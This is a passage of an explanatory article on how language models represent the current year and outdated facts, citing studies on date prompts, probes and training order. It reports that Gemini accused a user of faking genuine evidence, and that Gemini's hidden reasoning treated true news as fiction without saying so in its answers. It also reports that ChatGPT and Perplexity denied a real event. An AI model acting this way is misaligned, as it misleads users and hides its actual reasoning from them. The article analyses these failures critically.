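*p*ᵧ(was) + *p*ᵧ(were) < *p*ᵧ(is) + *p*ᵧ(are) + *p*ᵧ(will).

If the past-tense words are more probable than the present- and future-tense words for 2023 (55% to 45%) but less probable for 2024 (40% to 60%), the associative year is 2024. The researchers group the present with the future because "In 2025 there is" can introduce a current event or a scheduled one. In all 13 models they tested, these five words together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average.

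The 13 were base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Their training data ended between 2020 and 2023. The associative year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years (about 10 months). It was a year or two early in eight models, exact in four and a year late in one. Including a month in the prompt reduced the average error to about 9 months, and one model that was off by five years accounted for more than half of the remaining error.

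On the same models, the perplexity method was off by 2.71 years on average. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Cheng and colleagues designed that method to find knowledge that lags behind the declared cutoff. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, the perplexity method estimates September 2018 and the verb-tense method estimates 2024, while the training data end in December 2023. Both estimates could be reasonable if the training text mostly used the tenses of 2023 but contained old versions of many documents.

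The associative year seems to come from simple patterns in the training text. Between the two stages of Olmo 2's pretraining, it moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. The researchers counted how often each year appeared with each tense in the text for each stage, and these counts also shifted towards later years. The effect depends on an explicit year, though. The models still favoured the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", even though that event was in 2026, which was still in their future.

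A model's *stated year*, the year it gives when asked for the current one, comes from a later stage of training. Before post-training, the Olmo 2 models gave different years for ten differently worded prompts, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning on example conversations, they answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every four-digit number in those conversations, a small model gave 2223 as the current year, but its associative year stayed at 2022.

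The two years also depend on different internal processes. When the researchers used a refined form of activation patching to replace one small component of the internal state at the year in the sentence, the predicted tense changed to match the substituted year. This worked from the fourth layer to the twenty-second. They found no comparable location for the stated year, and the parts of the model that mattered most varied with the wording of the question.

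### Writing the date into the prompt

Developers usually supply the date in a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the prompt "The current year is [target year]" for every year from 1900 to 2250. They mainly tested a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that they had fine-tuned with a system prompt of this kind. Its stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, the rates were 50.7% and 1.4%.

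Among other recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both gave the right stated year every time. The associative year matched the target in only 1.1% of cases for the 9B model and in 53.3% for the 27B model, the best result of any model. A weight edit aimed at verb tense brought the associative year within six years of each of eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

The 1.7% success rate may understate how well prompting works for the years that matter in practice, because it includes target years as remote as 1900 and 2250. In the small Olmo 2 models, the associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all 6 successes out of 351 must be among the 12 target years in that range. Prompting may therefore work about half the time for years close to the cutoff. The study also measured verb tense, not whether models gave newer facts, although putting a date before a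 question can sometimes bring out a newer fact that the model already encodes.

It still makes sense to put the date in the system prompt, because it is easy to add, it usually corrects the year the model states, and the model needs it to work out how old a document is. But a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour has adjusted. The prompt can also give the model's knowledge cutoff, state how many months have passed since then, and tell the model to search for anything that could have changed in that time. A developer can then check the effect with indirect questions, such as asking the model to describe a conference held last month and seeing whether it treats the event as upcoming.

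Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which states that the model's knowledge is reliable up to the end of January 2026 and automatically inserts the current date and time. The prompt instructs the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in January 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date. For matters such as who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date and direct the user to web search. Without search, it should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after January 2026.

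These instructions cover both repeating old facts and rejecting new ones. But they give a single cutoff for every subject, so the model gets no warning that its knowledge of some subjects ends earlier. They also apply only to Anthropic's website and mobile apps, so a company that builds a product on Claude through the API has to supply its own date.

Anthropic also publishes a cutoff for each model. In mid-2026, its help page listed January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and July 2025 for Haiku 4.5. Fable 5's cutoff was therefore about five months before its release.

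OpenAI also declares cutoffs, and the one for GPT-4o in the table matches the model's behaviour. For newer information, OpenAI relies on search. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), OpenAI markets ChatGPT as searching or not depending on the question.

### When a model rejects true reports

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account, in which the model would not accept the date. When he showed it articles, images and Wikipedia entries, it accused him of faking them with generative AI and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways" in genuine pictures. Karpathy suspected that his version had a stale system prompt. He later realised that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool, and the model accepted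 the date once he turned it on.

An outdated system prompt can't explain all such cases. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* also describes a user whose system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated that date as part of a fictional scenario, but the edits it returned didn't mention this. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports similar reasoning in February 2026, even with search turned on. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini named the right person, but its reasoning had described the news results as "alternate reality or satire". Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so testing only those answers would have missed most of this reasoning.

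Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* traces part of the date confusion to fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed the confusion, while the one trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts largely did not.

Much of the effect came from the small share of prompts that mentioned dates. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced the confusion, and using Olmo's answers for them prevented it. Yet deleting those prompts made almost no difference. Google DeepMind presents these results as preliminary, but they suggest that removing bad examples may not be enough, so developers should add examples of handling recent dates well.

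A more public failure followed on 3 January 2026, the day US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, *Wired* asked the free default versions of several chatbots why this had happened, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, said that no credible reporting supported the claim, that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

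*Wired* attributed the errors to training cutoffs, and the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR disagreed, because its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the system had failed to search the first time. Far more coverage was available by 5 January, but other chatbots had answered correctly on the first morning, which supports CJR's explanation. A Perplexity spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources, so the answer may have relied on old data.

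### How to treat surprising new evidence

Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president in late 2025, and that date should have made it more cautious. His presidency then is consistent with his capture on 3 January 2026. Before rejecting a report, a model should compare the date of the alleged event with the date of its newest relevant evidence. If the event is later, the older evidence can affect how likely it seems but can't show that it didn't happen.

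The model should then search for the reported event. Finding nothing is informative only if the search could have found the event. Suppose a model gives a user's report a 50% chance of being true, then searches and finds nothing. If the search covers that morning's news and would find a real event of this size 95% of the time, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5), or about 5%. If the newest document in the index is from the previous month, the search would find nothing whether or not the report is true, so the probability stays at 50%.

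*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found both weaknesses in systems that check videos. One model labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake because it rated the injury "highly improbable". Another treated a lack of supporting evidence as proof that a video was false.

Some suspicion is still useful, because a model that accepted every recent-looking document would be easy to fool. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Gemini's disbelief was a side effect of training it to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. But true and false reports of recent events both go beyond what a model learned in training, so a conflict with its memory is weak evidence that a report is false. The model can judge a report better by checking who published it, whether independent outlets confirm it, and whether the model found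 it through its own search or the user pasted it in. Gemini was reasonable to want more evidence than Karpathy's images, which he could have made himself, but unreasonable to be certain they were fake.

If a model can't search, it can give its most recent information with a date and neither confirm nor deny the newer claim. When asked about Maduro, ChatGPT could have said that he was president when its training data ended in September 2024, that it had no information about the 16 months since, and that the user should check a current news source.

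## Why a model gives the older of two answers it knows

After a company extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, a model without a search tool may still give a customer the old figure. The model's training data may have contained nothing about the change. In that case, no wording of the question will reliably produce the right answer, and someone has to supply the new policy through search or further training. Alternatively, the training data may have contained both numbers, and the model gives "30" the higher probability. The newer answer is then already in the weights, and adding a date to the question may be enough to bring it out.

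Hossain and colleagues proposed a test that separates the two. They use the term *parametric temporal conflict* for a model that encodes a newer fact but favours the older one when the question has no date. A conflict has to meet two conditions:

*P*(older | question) > *P*(newer | question)

*P*(newer | question with a date) > *P*(older | question with a date)

Suppose a model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "60" a probability of 0.3 when the question has no date. The model has a conflict if adding a date changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, but not if it only changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The written definition requires the newer answer to lead by a wide margin when the question is dated, but the researchers counted every case in which it came out ahead.

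The conditions only compare two answers, so a model that knows neither could meet them by chance. The researchers therefore keep a record only if the newer answer has an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a probability of about 5% per token) when the question has a date. Below that threshold, they treat the newer fact as missing.

The filter is fairly lenient, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the others a probability close to 1. The average log probability is then about −2.3, so the name passes, although the model would almost never write it.

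### What the test found

The researchers took 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. A program accepted a change only if the earlier holder had been in the post for at least 180 days and the successor started within 60 days of the earlier holder leaving. Each record has an undated question, such as "Who is the head coach of Inter Milan?", and a dated version that begins "As of" and names a time in the successor's term.

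| Base model | Records that pass the filter | Conflicts among them | Conflicts where a date prefix brings out the newer answer | Conflicts where patching does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% | 82% |

The date prefix is a short phrase, such as "In 2020:", placed before the undated question. The researchers had selected these cases because a similar date cue worked, so the prefix's success rate of 61% to 81% shows how often a second wording agrees with the first. Across all the records, a date has a much smaller effect. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the newer answer on 46.0% of them without a date and on 50.5% with one.

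Those totals also hide changes in the wrong direction. Adding a date moved Llama from the older answer to the newer one on 7.3% of all records, and the published rates imply that it moved the model the other way on 2.8%. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures are 2.4% and 1.9%. In some of the conflicts, the model is probably about as likely to give one answer as the other, so any change of wording could change which one it gives.

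The patching results also need careful reading, because the researchers patched only the last token's state, one layer at a time, and the table gives the rate for the most effective layer. In Llama this was the final layer, where the copied state almost fully determines the next token, so a high rate is unsurprising. Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers in any of the models, which is more informative. Until then, the last token's state seems to contain little that would change the answer.

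The researchers also tried adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, calculated from the average difference that a date makes. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this produced the newer answer in 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% for a random list of the same size. In Mistral, the figures were 29% and 24%, which is much weaker evidence that a single direction in the internal state controls the choice.

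These results all compare the probabilities of two given names. When the models wrote their own answers to a held-out set of conflict questions, the date prefix produced the newer name only 1% to 15% of the time. They often wrote something else, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so these low rates may not apply to chat models. But the study doesn't show that a date would fix most outdated answers in practice. It covers four small base models and one kind of fact. Its records come from known changes rather than users' questions, so the conflict rates don't estimate how often users meet the problem.

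### Is the older answer simply more common?

The usual explanation is that the older fact appears more often in the training text. Suppose people mention the shop's refund period 100 times a month, and the training text ends in December 2025, after 50 months of the 30-day rule and 10 months of the 60-day rule. The training text then contains "30" about 5,000 times and "60" about 1,000 times. Giving the model a date can still help, because "60" is the more common number in text that mentions late 2025.

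A 2024 result from Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested LLaMa2, whose training data ended in September 2022, on questions that had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Its answers best matched the facts of 2019. They suggested that this was because the training data contained less text about recent facts, but they did not check the data.

Hossain and colleagues tested the explanation only indirectly, by comparing models. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Llama, which has a later cutoff, also had a substantial rate for 2022 to 2024. This makes sense if conflicts occur only when a change is old enough for the new name to have entered the training text but recent enough that the old name is still more common there.

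Over all 8,746 records, the models favoured the older name in only 53% to 54% of cases, which is harder to interpret. This may be because the models know neither name in many of the records, and because some of the changes date from 2010, so the successor has had years to appear in text. If frequency is the cause, the models should usually favour the newer name in those older cases. Separating the records by how long each person had been in the news before the cutoff would test this.

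The researchers also compared which records were in conflict for each model. Mistral and Llama had 193 of these records in common and the two Qwen models had 38, which the researchers took as a sign that the recency of the training data matters more than the model family. But Mistral and Llama also have more conflicts overall, so a larger overlap is to be expected. By a rough calculation from the published counts, both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce. This suggests that the conflicts are not just noise, but it isn't evidence that recency matters more than family.

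Researchers could test the role of frequency more directly by counting how often each name appears in an open training collection, such as Olmo 3's, and checking whether the ratio predicts which name the model gives more often. They could also train small models on text in which they control the ratio. For now, frequency is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

### Naming the year, or training toward it

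The easiest remedy is to put a year at the start of the question. The wording matters, because Hossain and colleagues also tried the instruction "Answer with the current, most up-to-date fact", which brought out the newer name in only 15% to 42% of conflicts. One likely reason is that people write "current" in every year, so the word isn't tied to any particular answer. In a comparison group without conflicts, adding the year left 93% to 98% of the answers unchanged.

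However, the researchers knew when each successor took office and chose a year to match. A user who doesn't know about the change can only give today's date, which may be well after the training cutoff, so the model may have no training text from that year to draw on.

Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with *target-year fine-tuning*, which trains a model to answer as of a chosen year even when the question contains no date. They built a set of 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables and drew the training and test questions from different pages. For fine-tuning, they selected the 5,000 training questions on which the model's sampled answers came closest to the right answer for the target year. They wanted to change which of its stored answers the model used, without teaching it new ones.

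Each answer's score was its word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The largest LLaMa2 model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 before any changes. It scored 27.4 when the prompt named 2022 and included five examples with answers from that year, and 27.9 after fine-tuning with no year in the prompt. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model toward recent facts, so the gain did not come just from practice with the question format.

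Since prompting did almost as well, the main advantage of fine-tuning is that users don't have to mention a year. But fine-tuning builds one year into the model. The customer with a dispute from August 2024 needs an older answer, and next year's customers will need a newer one.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a more flexible version, which trains the model to give the year of its latest information on the subject before answering. It scored slightly lower against the 2022 answers, at 25.7, but did best when they accepted any answer that had been correct since 2000. It also gives the reader a date to check, though that date may be wrong. The model dates from 2023, and even the best score was low. For a policy that someone can look up, search is a better remedy than either method.

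### Can a system tell which answers are outdated?

A system that could recognise its outdated answers would need to look up only those. Low confidence is a poor sign that an answer is outdated, because a model can be very confident about a fact that used to be true. Several researchers have therefore tried a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as its input.

Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the undated question whether a model had a conflict. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen conflict scores higher than a randomly chosen non-conflict, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on organisations, teams and countries that were not in its training data. At the main threshold they tested, it caught 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

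Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reported much higher scores, of 0.80 to 0.93, for a similar probe on six small chat models. But their probe instead predicts whether the answer to a question has changed since the model's training cutoff. When it has, the newer fact is normally missing from the weights, so the model does not hold both answers.

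An example with three football coaches shows the difference. Coach A leaves in 2020, B takes over until 2023, and C has had the job since then. If a model with a 2022 cutoff is wrong about the current coach, it can fail in several ways:

- It names A, who had already left before the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues call this *stale recall*.
- It names B, who was still the coach at the cutoff.
- It names D, who never coached the team. They call this *confabulation*.

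A second probe separated stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This could be useful, since a stale answer at least used to be true. The result is less certain for Qwen-2.5, which gave only 18 stale answers in the whole dataset. Also, a name with no match in Wikidata may still belong to a real coach.

If the model's cutoff is instead 2024, C took over before the cutoff, so a model that still names B may have learned both names and chosen the older one. This case is the closest to the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues studied, but Elbadry and colleagues did not check whether the model could also produce C. In all six models, their main probe gave such answers negative scores on average, so it predicted no change since the cutoff. That prediction is correct, but a system relying on it would accept the wrong answer.

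The two results are therefore compatible, though other differences between the studies may also matter. Hossain and colleagues used base models and trained their probes on only 123 to 399 conflicts per model. Elbadry and colleagues used chat models and read the internal state at the start of the answer, when the model had already selected a name or part of one. Running each probe on the other study's cases would show how much these differences matter.

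It may seem odd that a model's internal state could reveal a change that happened after its training. The state can't contain the event, but it can contain signs that a change was likely, such as how often a post changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues checked how far that information goes on its own with the score

*s* = 1 − *e*^(−*ρg*),

where *ρ* is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and *g* is the number of years since. This is the chance of at least one change, on the same steady-rate assumption as for the refund rule. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.71 without using the model at all, and the probe reached 0.91 on the same questions. The probe must therefore be using more than the past rate of change.

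The researchers also gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, so the score doesn't depend only on the question. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so part of the difference may come from the probes and not from what the models encode.

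In a simulation, the researchers let a system look up 20% of its answers. Choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the change-rate formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about its first token. Random checks would catch 20%. The formula suits developers who use a closed model because it needs only a history of past changes, but it can't rank facts that have never changed, which were 8% of the questions.

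### How a year changes the answer

A model that stores several answers to one question must somehow match the year to the right one. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) examined how models do this. A *temporal anchor* is an expression that fixes the time of a question, such as "In 2010" in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct continuation is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only facts whose answer changed over time and which the model got right for at least two years with different answers.

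A model passes information from earlier words to later ones through an operation called attention. The researchers blocked attention to the year from different parts of the sentence and found two routes by which the year affects the answer.

One way the year affects the answer is through the subject. In the early and middle layers, the internal state at "Cristiano Ronaldo" takes in information about the year and becomes specific to the player in that year. When the researchers copied that state from the 2020 sentence into the 2010 one, Juventus became more likely and Real Madrid less likely, while the probabilities of his clubs in other years hardly changed.

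In the other route, information passes directly from the year to the last word of the sentence, starting in the middle layers. When it arrives, it does not yet favour either club. Later *feed-forward blocks*, which process each word's state separately, turn it into a preference for one of them. When the researchers held the output of these blocks fixed, this route had almost no effect.

The two effects are roughly additive, and most questions involve both. Their relative sizes depend on the kind of fact. The subject route accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political and other offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

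This suggests putting the year at the start of a question about an office holder. A model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at a name can include the year only if the year comes before the name. Niwa and colleagues could not test the reverse order without making the English sentences unnatural, so this advice is only a reasonable guess. Zhao and colleagues gained about ten points even with the year at the end of the question.

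The subject route may also matter less in chat models. Elbadry and colleagues ran a similar patching experiment on six of them. In four, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, copying the state at the subject had almost no effect, while copying the state at the last token restored most of the answer. They attribute this to the extra tokens that the chat format adds before each reply. Niwa and colleagues used plain sentences with five worked examples, so the route a model uses may depend on the prompt format.

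Knowing where a model represents years has not yet produced a better remedy than stating the year. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, broke the feed-forward blocks of three small models into thousands of simpler features and looked for those that respond to years. Suppressing 31 general year features in Gemma 2 2B largely removed the effect of stating a year.

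Amplifying the features for one year was much less effective. For 2020, it raised the model's score on undated questions from 0.07 to 0.18, while naming the year in the question gave 0.35. For 2024, it raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.09. Govindan and colleagues suggest that the features for the chosen year were competing with words still in the question, such as "most recent".

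## Training on old documents with and without their dates

Naming a year in a question helps only if the model learned in training to associate the fact with that year, and most training text has no date. A developer training a new model can drop old documents, give them less weight, train on documents in chronological order, or keep everything and attach the dates. This choice determines which facts later fine-tuning toward a target year can bring out.

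### Dropping old documents or giving them less weight

There is some evidence for preferring recent text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examines three large web collections and finds that their documents have changed over the years in length, subject and wording. A model's predictions get steadily worse as the gap between its training text and the test text grows, and they worsen more when the test text is newer than the training text than when it is older. So a developer who has to leave out some documents would seem to lose less by leaving out old ones. But this result concerns web text in general, which also changes in ways unrelated to facts.

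Weighting documents by age is also an imprecise way to correct a single fact. In the earlier example of 50 months of text with the 30-day rule followed by 10 months with the 60-day rule, "60" accounts for one in six mentions of the deadline. Halving a document's weight for every year of its age raises that share only to 45%. Halving it every six months raises the share to 69%, but a five-year-old document then counts for about a thousandth as much as a new one. The instructions for returning an item would almost vanish from training along with the old deadline.

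Dropping old text would also weaken some durable knowledge, because the web covers it unevenly from year to year. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models with the same design, each trained on pages from a different crawl year between 2017 and 2024. They measured how much the scores for a fixed question and its correct answer varied between models. One of the more variable items was the fact that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it hits a planet's surface, which didn't change over those years. A developer who drops several years of text may lose facts like this without removing every expired claim, since each year's crawl also contains older pages.

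### Putting the date in front of the text

*Date conditioning* means training a model on documents preceded by their dates. The idea goes back to Dhingra and colleagues, who put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before sentences from news articles. The model had to fill in hidden names and dates and could use the year as a clue. It learned *P*(*y* | *x*, *t*), the probability of missing text *y* given the surrounding text *x* and the time *t*.

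Of the ten passages about the refund period, seven have "30" and three have "60". Without dates, the model can only learn to give these numbers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If each passage begins with an accurate date, the model can give a probability close to 1 to "30" in passages dated before 1 March 2025 and to "60" in later ones.

Dhingra and colleagues continued training T5, an earlier language model from Google, on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. They compared one model trained without dates, nine models each trained on a single year, and one model trained with dates. None of the models trained on news from 2019 or 2020. The scores below measure word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

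| Model | Total parameters | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 | Hidden words in news, 2010–18 | Hidden words in news, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model without dates | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| One model with dates | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

Dates improved every score, but only by about 1.5 to 2.5 points. The model without dates did better on facts that stayed true for many years and worse on those that lasted less than five, for which it often named whoever had been most prominent during the training period. The yearly models had the opposite strengths. The model with dates fell between these extremes, so dates may slightly reduce accuracy on long-lasting facts.

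Larger models gained more from dates, in tests of models with up to 11 billion parameters. The benefit shrank when the researchers extended the training period back to 2004, probably because the model had more dated facts to memorise.

Dates also made the model easier to update. Continuing to train it on new articles worked about as well as retraining on everything, took 30 times fewer steps, and caused no loss of older facts, probably because the new facts are tied to a new year and don't have to replace the old ones. When the model was asked about years further in the future, its uncertainty also seemed to grow fastest for facts that change often, although this finding rests on a small set of handwritten questions.

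### How much a date can help

Zhao and Zhu worked out the most a model can gain from knowing the year. Let *I* be the fact in question (such as a certain person's employer), *V* its value, and *Y* the year of the record. As before, training penalises the model by −log *p* for each value it has to predict, which is in bits when the logarithm is to base 2.

A model that ignores the year has to give the same probabilities, *r*(*V* | *I*), every time a fact comes up. Its average penalty has two parts:

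average of −log₂ *r*(*V* | *I*) = *H*(*V* | *I*) + *D*

*H*(*V* | *I*) is the entropy, which measures how mixed the values are in the data. *D* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual shares. It is never negative, and it is zero when they match exactly, so the lowest possible penalty is *H*(*V* | *I*). By the same reasoning, the lowest penalty for a model that uses the year is *H*(*V* | *I*, *Y*). The difference between them is the most that the year can save:

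*H*(*V* | *I*) − *H*(*V* | *I*, *Y*) = *MI*(*V*; *Y* | *I*)

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information* between value and year, which measures how much the year helps predict the value once the fact is identified.

A person's birthday is the same in every record. A model can predict it perfectly without the year, so the gain is 0 bits.

Suppose a person changed employer once, at the end of a year, halfway through the period the records cover. In shuffled data without the year, a model can do no better than give each employer a probability of one half, for a loss of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per record. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give an average loss of 1.74 bits. With the year, the model can give the right employer a probability of 1 every time, which reduces the loss to zero, a gain of 1 bit per record.

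When the records are in chronological order, a short stretch of training usually contains only one of the two employers, so including the year saves 0 bits. Even in a stretch with 99 records from the first employer and one from the second, the year saves at most 0.08 bits per record.

The same formula shows why accurate dates matter. In the ten refund passages, knowing the date can save 0.88 bits per passage if everyone stopped writing "30" on the day the rule changed. If two of the seven passages with "30" are instead forum posts from after the change, the later text contains two mentions of "30" and three of "60", and the possible saving falls to 0.40 bits. Crawl dates reduce the saving in a similar way, because they put a new date on an old page.

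A research paper can illustrate the idea, although Zhao and Zhu did not test it on papers. Suppose that half the training passages about the top score on Humanity's Last Exam date from early 2025 and give 8%, while the other half date from late 2026 and give 74%. Knowing the date reduces the model's prediction loss on the top score by 1 bit. It doesn't help the model predict the definition of calibration or o1's own score of 8.0%, which are the same in both years. In principle, then, a developer can put one date on a whole document without sorting its claims, because training will reward the model for using that date only where the value varies with it.

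This calculation sets an upper limit on the gain, which training may not reach. It also covers only the penalty during training, when the date is present, so a model could achieve the full gain and still give an outdated answer to an undated question.

### Shuffled or chronological order

Zhao and Zhu generated biographies of at least 25,000 invented people to test the effect of order. Each person appears in 1,000 records between 2000 and 2024, and each record gives six attributes. The birthday and birth city never change, the university and field of study change about three times, and the employer and the employer's city change about ten times. They arranged the records chronologically or at random and put the year on all, half or none of them, which produced six collections. They trained models with 110 million, 350 million and 682 million parameters on each collection.

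The models trained on shuffled records with dates could soon answer questions about any period. Those trained in chronological order did well on the records they had just been trained on but lost accuracy on earlier ones, even though every record began with its year. This pattern repeated on each pass through the data.

The formula explains why the year went largely unused. In a stretch of the chronological data, knowing the year could save at most 0.01 bits per record, compared with 0.69 bits in the shuffled data. Activation patching was consistent with this. The effect of the year appeared at once in the shuffled model but built up slowly through the layers of the chronological model. So a date may help little unless records from different years are mixed together.

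The one clear advantage of chronological training was that it made models easier to update. The researchers taught each model new facts by training a small set of extra weights, and counted the steps until the new value overtook the old one. Models trained in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than their counterparts trained in shuffled order. Among models trained with dates, the smallest chronological one needed 53 steps to replace a fact, compared with 73 for its shuffled counterpart. Among those trained without dates, the largest chronological one needed 49, compared with 118.

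Zhao and Zhu predict the number of steps with the formula

*N* ≈ *D*₀ / (*η* × *A* × *G*),

where *D*₀ is the old value's initial lead in log-probability, *η* is the learning rate, *A* is a fitted constant and *G* is the size of the first gradient, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights would reduce the penalty. The chronological models had a much larger *G*, so they closed the gap faster. Across all the models, the predictions correlate with the actual number of steps at 0.91, but the formula can exaggerate the difference. For the smallest models with dates, the published ratios imply a saving of about half, when the actual saving was 27%.

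Dates seem to recover part of this advantage for shuffled training. The largest shuffled model needed 118 steps without dates and 87.5 with them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models with dates also received dated updates.

The researchers then combined the two orders by shuffling the older records and keeping each person's records from 2021 to 2024 in sequence. Of all the arrangements they tried, only this one did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. Updating a model trained this way took 16% to 44% fewer steps than updating one trained on a shuffled version of the same records, and the updates damaged fewer historical facts. The method also worked on descriptions of software tools, with version numbers in place of years.

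Another test used Gemma-2-9B-it, a finished chat model from Google with 9 billion parameters. After further training on older records that were dated and shuffled, and on recent records in chronological order, its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. When all of the same records were shuffled instead, later updates took 1.8 times as many training steps.

Program-generated biographies are much tidier than the web, where people keep repeating facts long after they expire. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) tested training in chronological order on real web pages, without adding dates. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens of web crawls, in order from 2018 to 2025, and compared it with a model of the same size trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to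 2024. The two models did about equally well on general tests.

On multiple-choice questions about changing facts, where guessing gives about 25%, the sequential model scored 38.6% for 2024 and 32.4% for 2020. The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and was close to guessing for 2024. Fabre and colleagues suspect that it did better on older facts because they recur in successive crawls, which fits the frequency explanation for why models prefer outdated names.

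The sequential model had an advantage in the comparison for 2024 because it was also trained on the 2025 crawl, which has many pages about 2024. But earlier versions of the sequential model, saved after each year's crawl, also did best on the year just before their training ended. The order of the training data therefore probably explains at least part of the difference.

### Adding new text without losing the old

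Few developers can afford to retrain a large model from scratch whenever the web changes. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied the cheaper alternative of continuing to train the same model as new text arrives. They updated models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 114 Common Crawl collections dated May 2013 to July 2024, one collection at a time.

Models trained only on the newest text became worse at predicting older text. On earlier months, the 3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity about 8.5% higher than a reference model trained on all the months together. The best remedy was *replay*, mixing old text into each update. When old text made up half of each update and the learning rate fell gradually over the years, this gap disappeared, but perplexity on the current month rose from about 1% below the reference to about 1.6% above it. Replay and the falling learning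 rate together roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

If every month seen so far gets an equal share of each update, only 1% of the text in the hundredth update is new. Li and colleagues found that replaying old text this way reduced performance on current text too much.

The right amount of replay also depended on the subject. Replay helped on mathematics questions and the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library, but hurt on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and the documentation of PyTorch, a library released in 2016. This resembles the split between durable and expired claims, but between whole subjects. Expiry only partly explains the pattern, since web pages from before 2016 are useless for learning PyTorch simply because they don't mention it.

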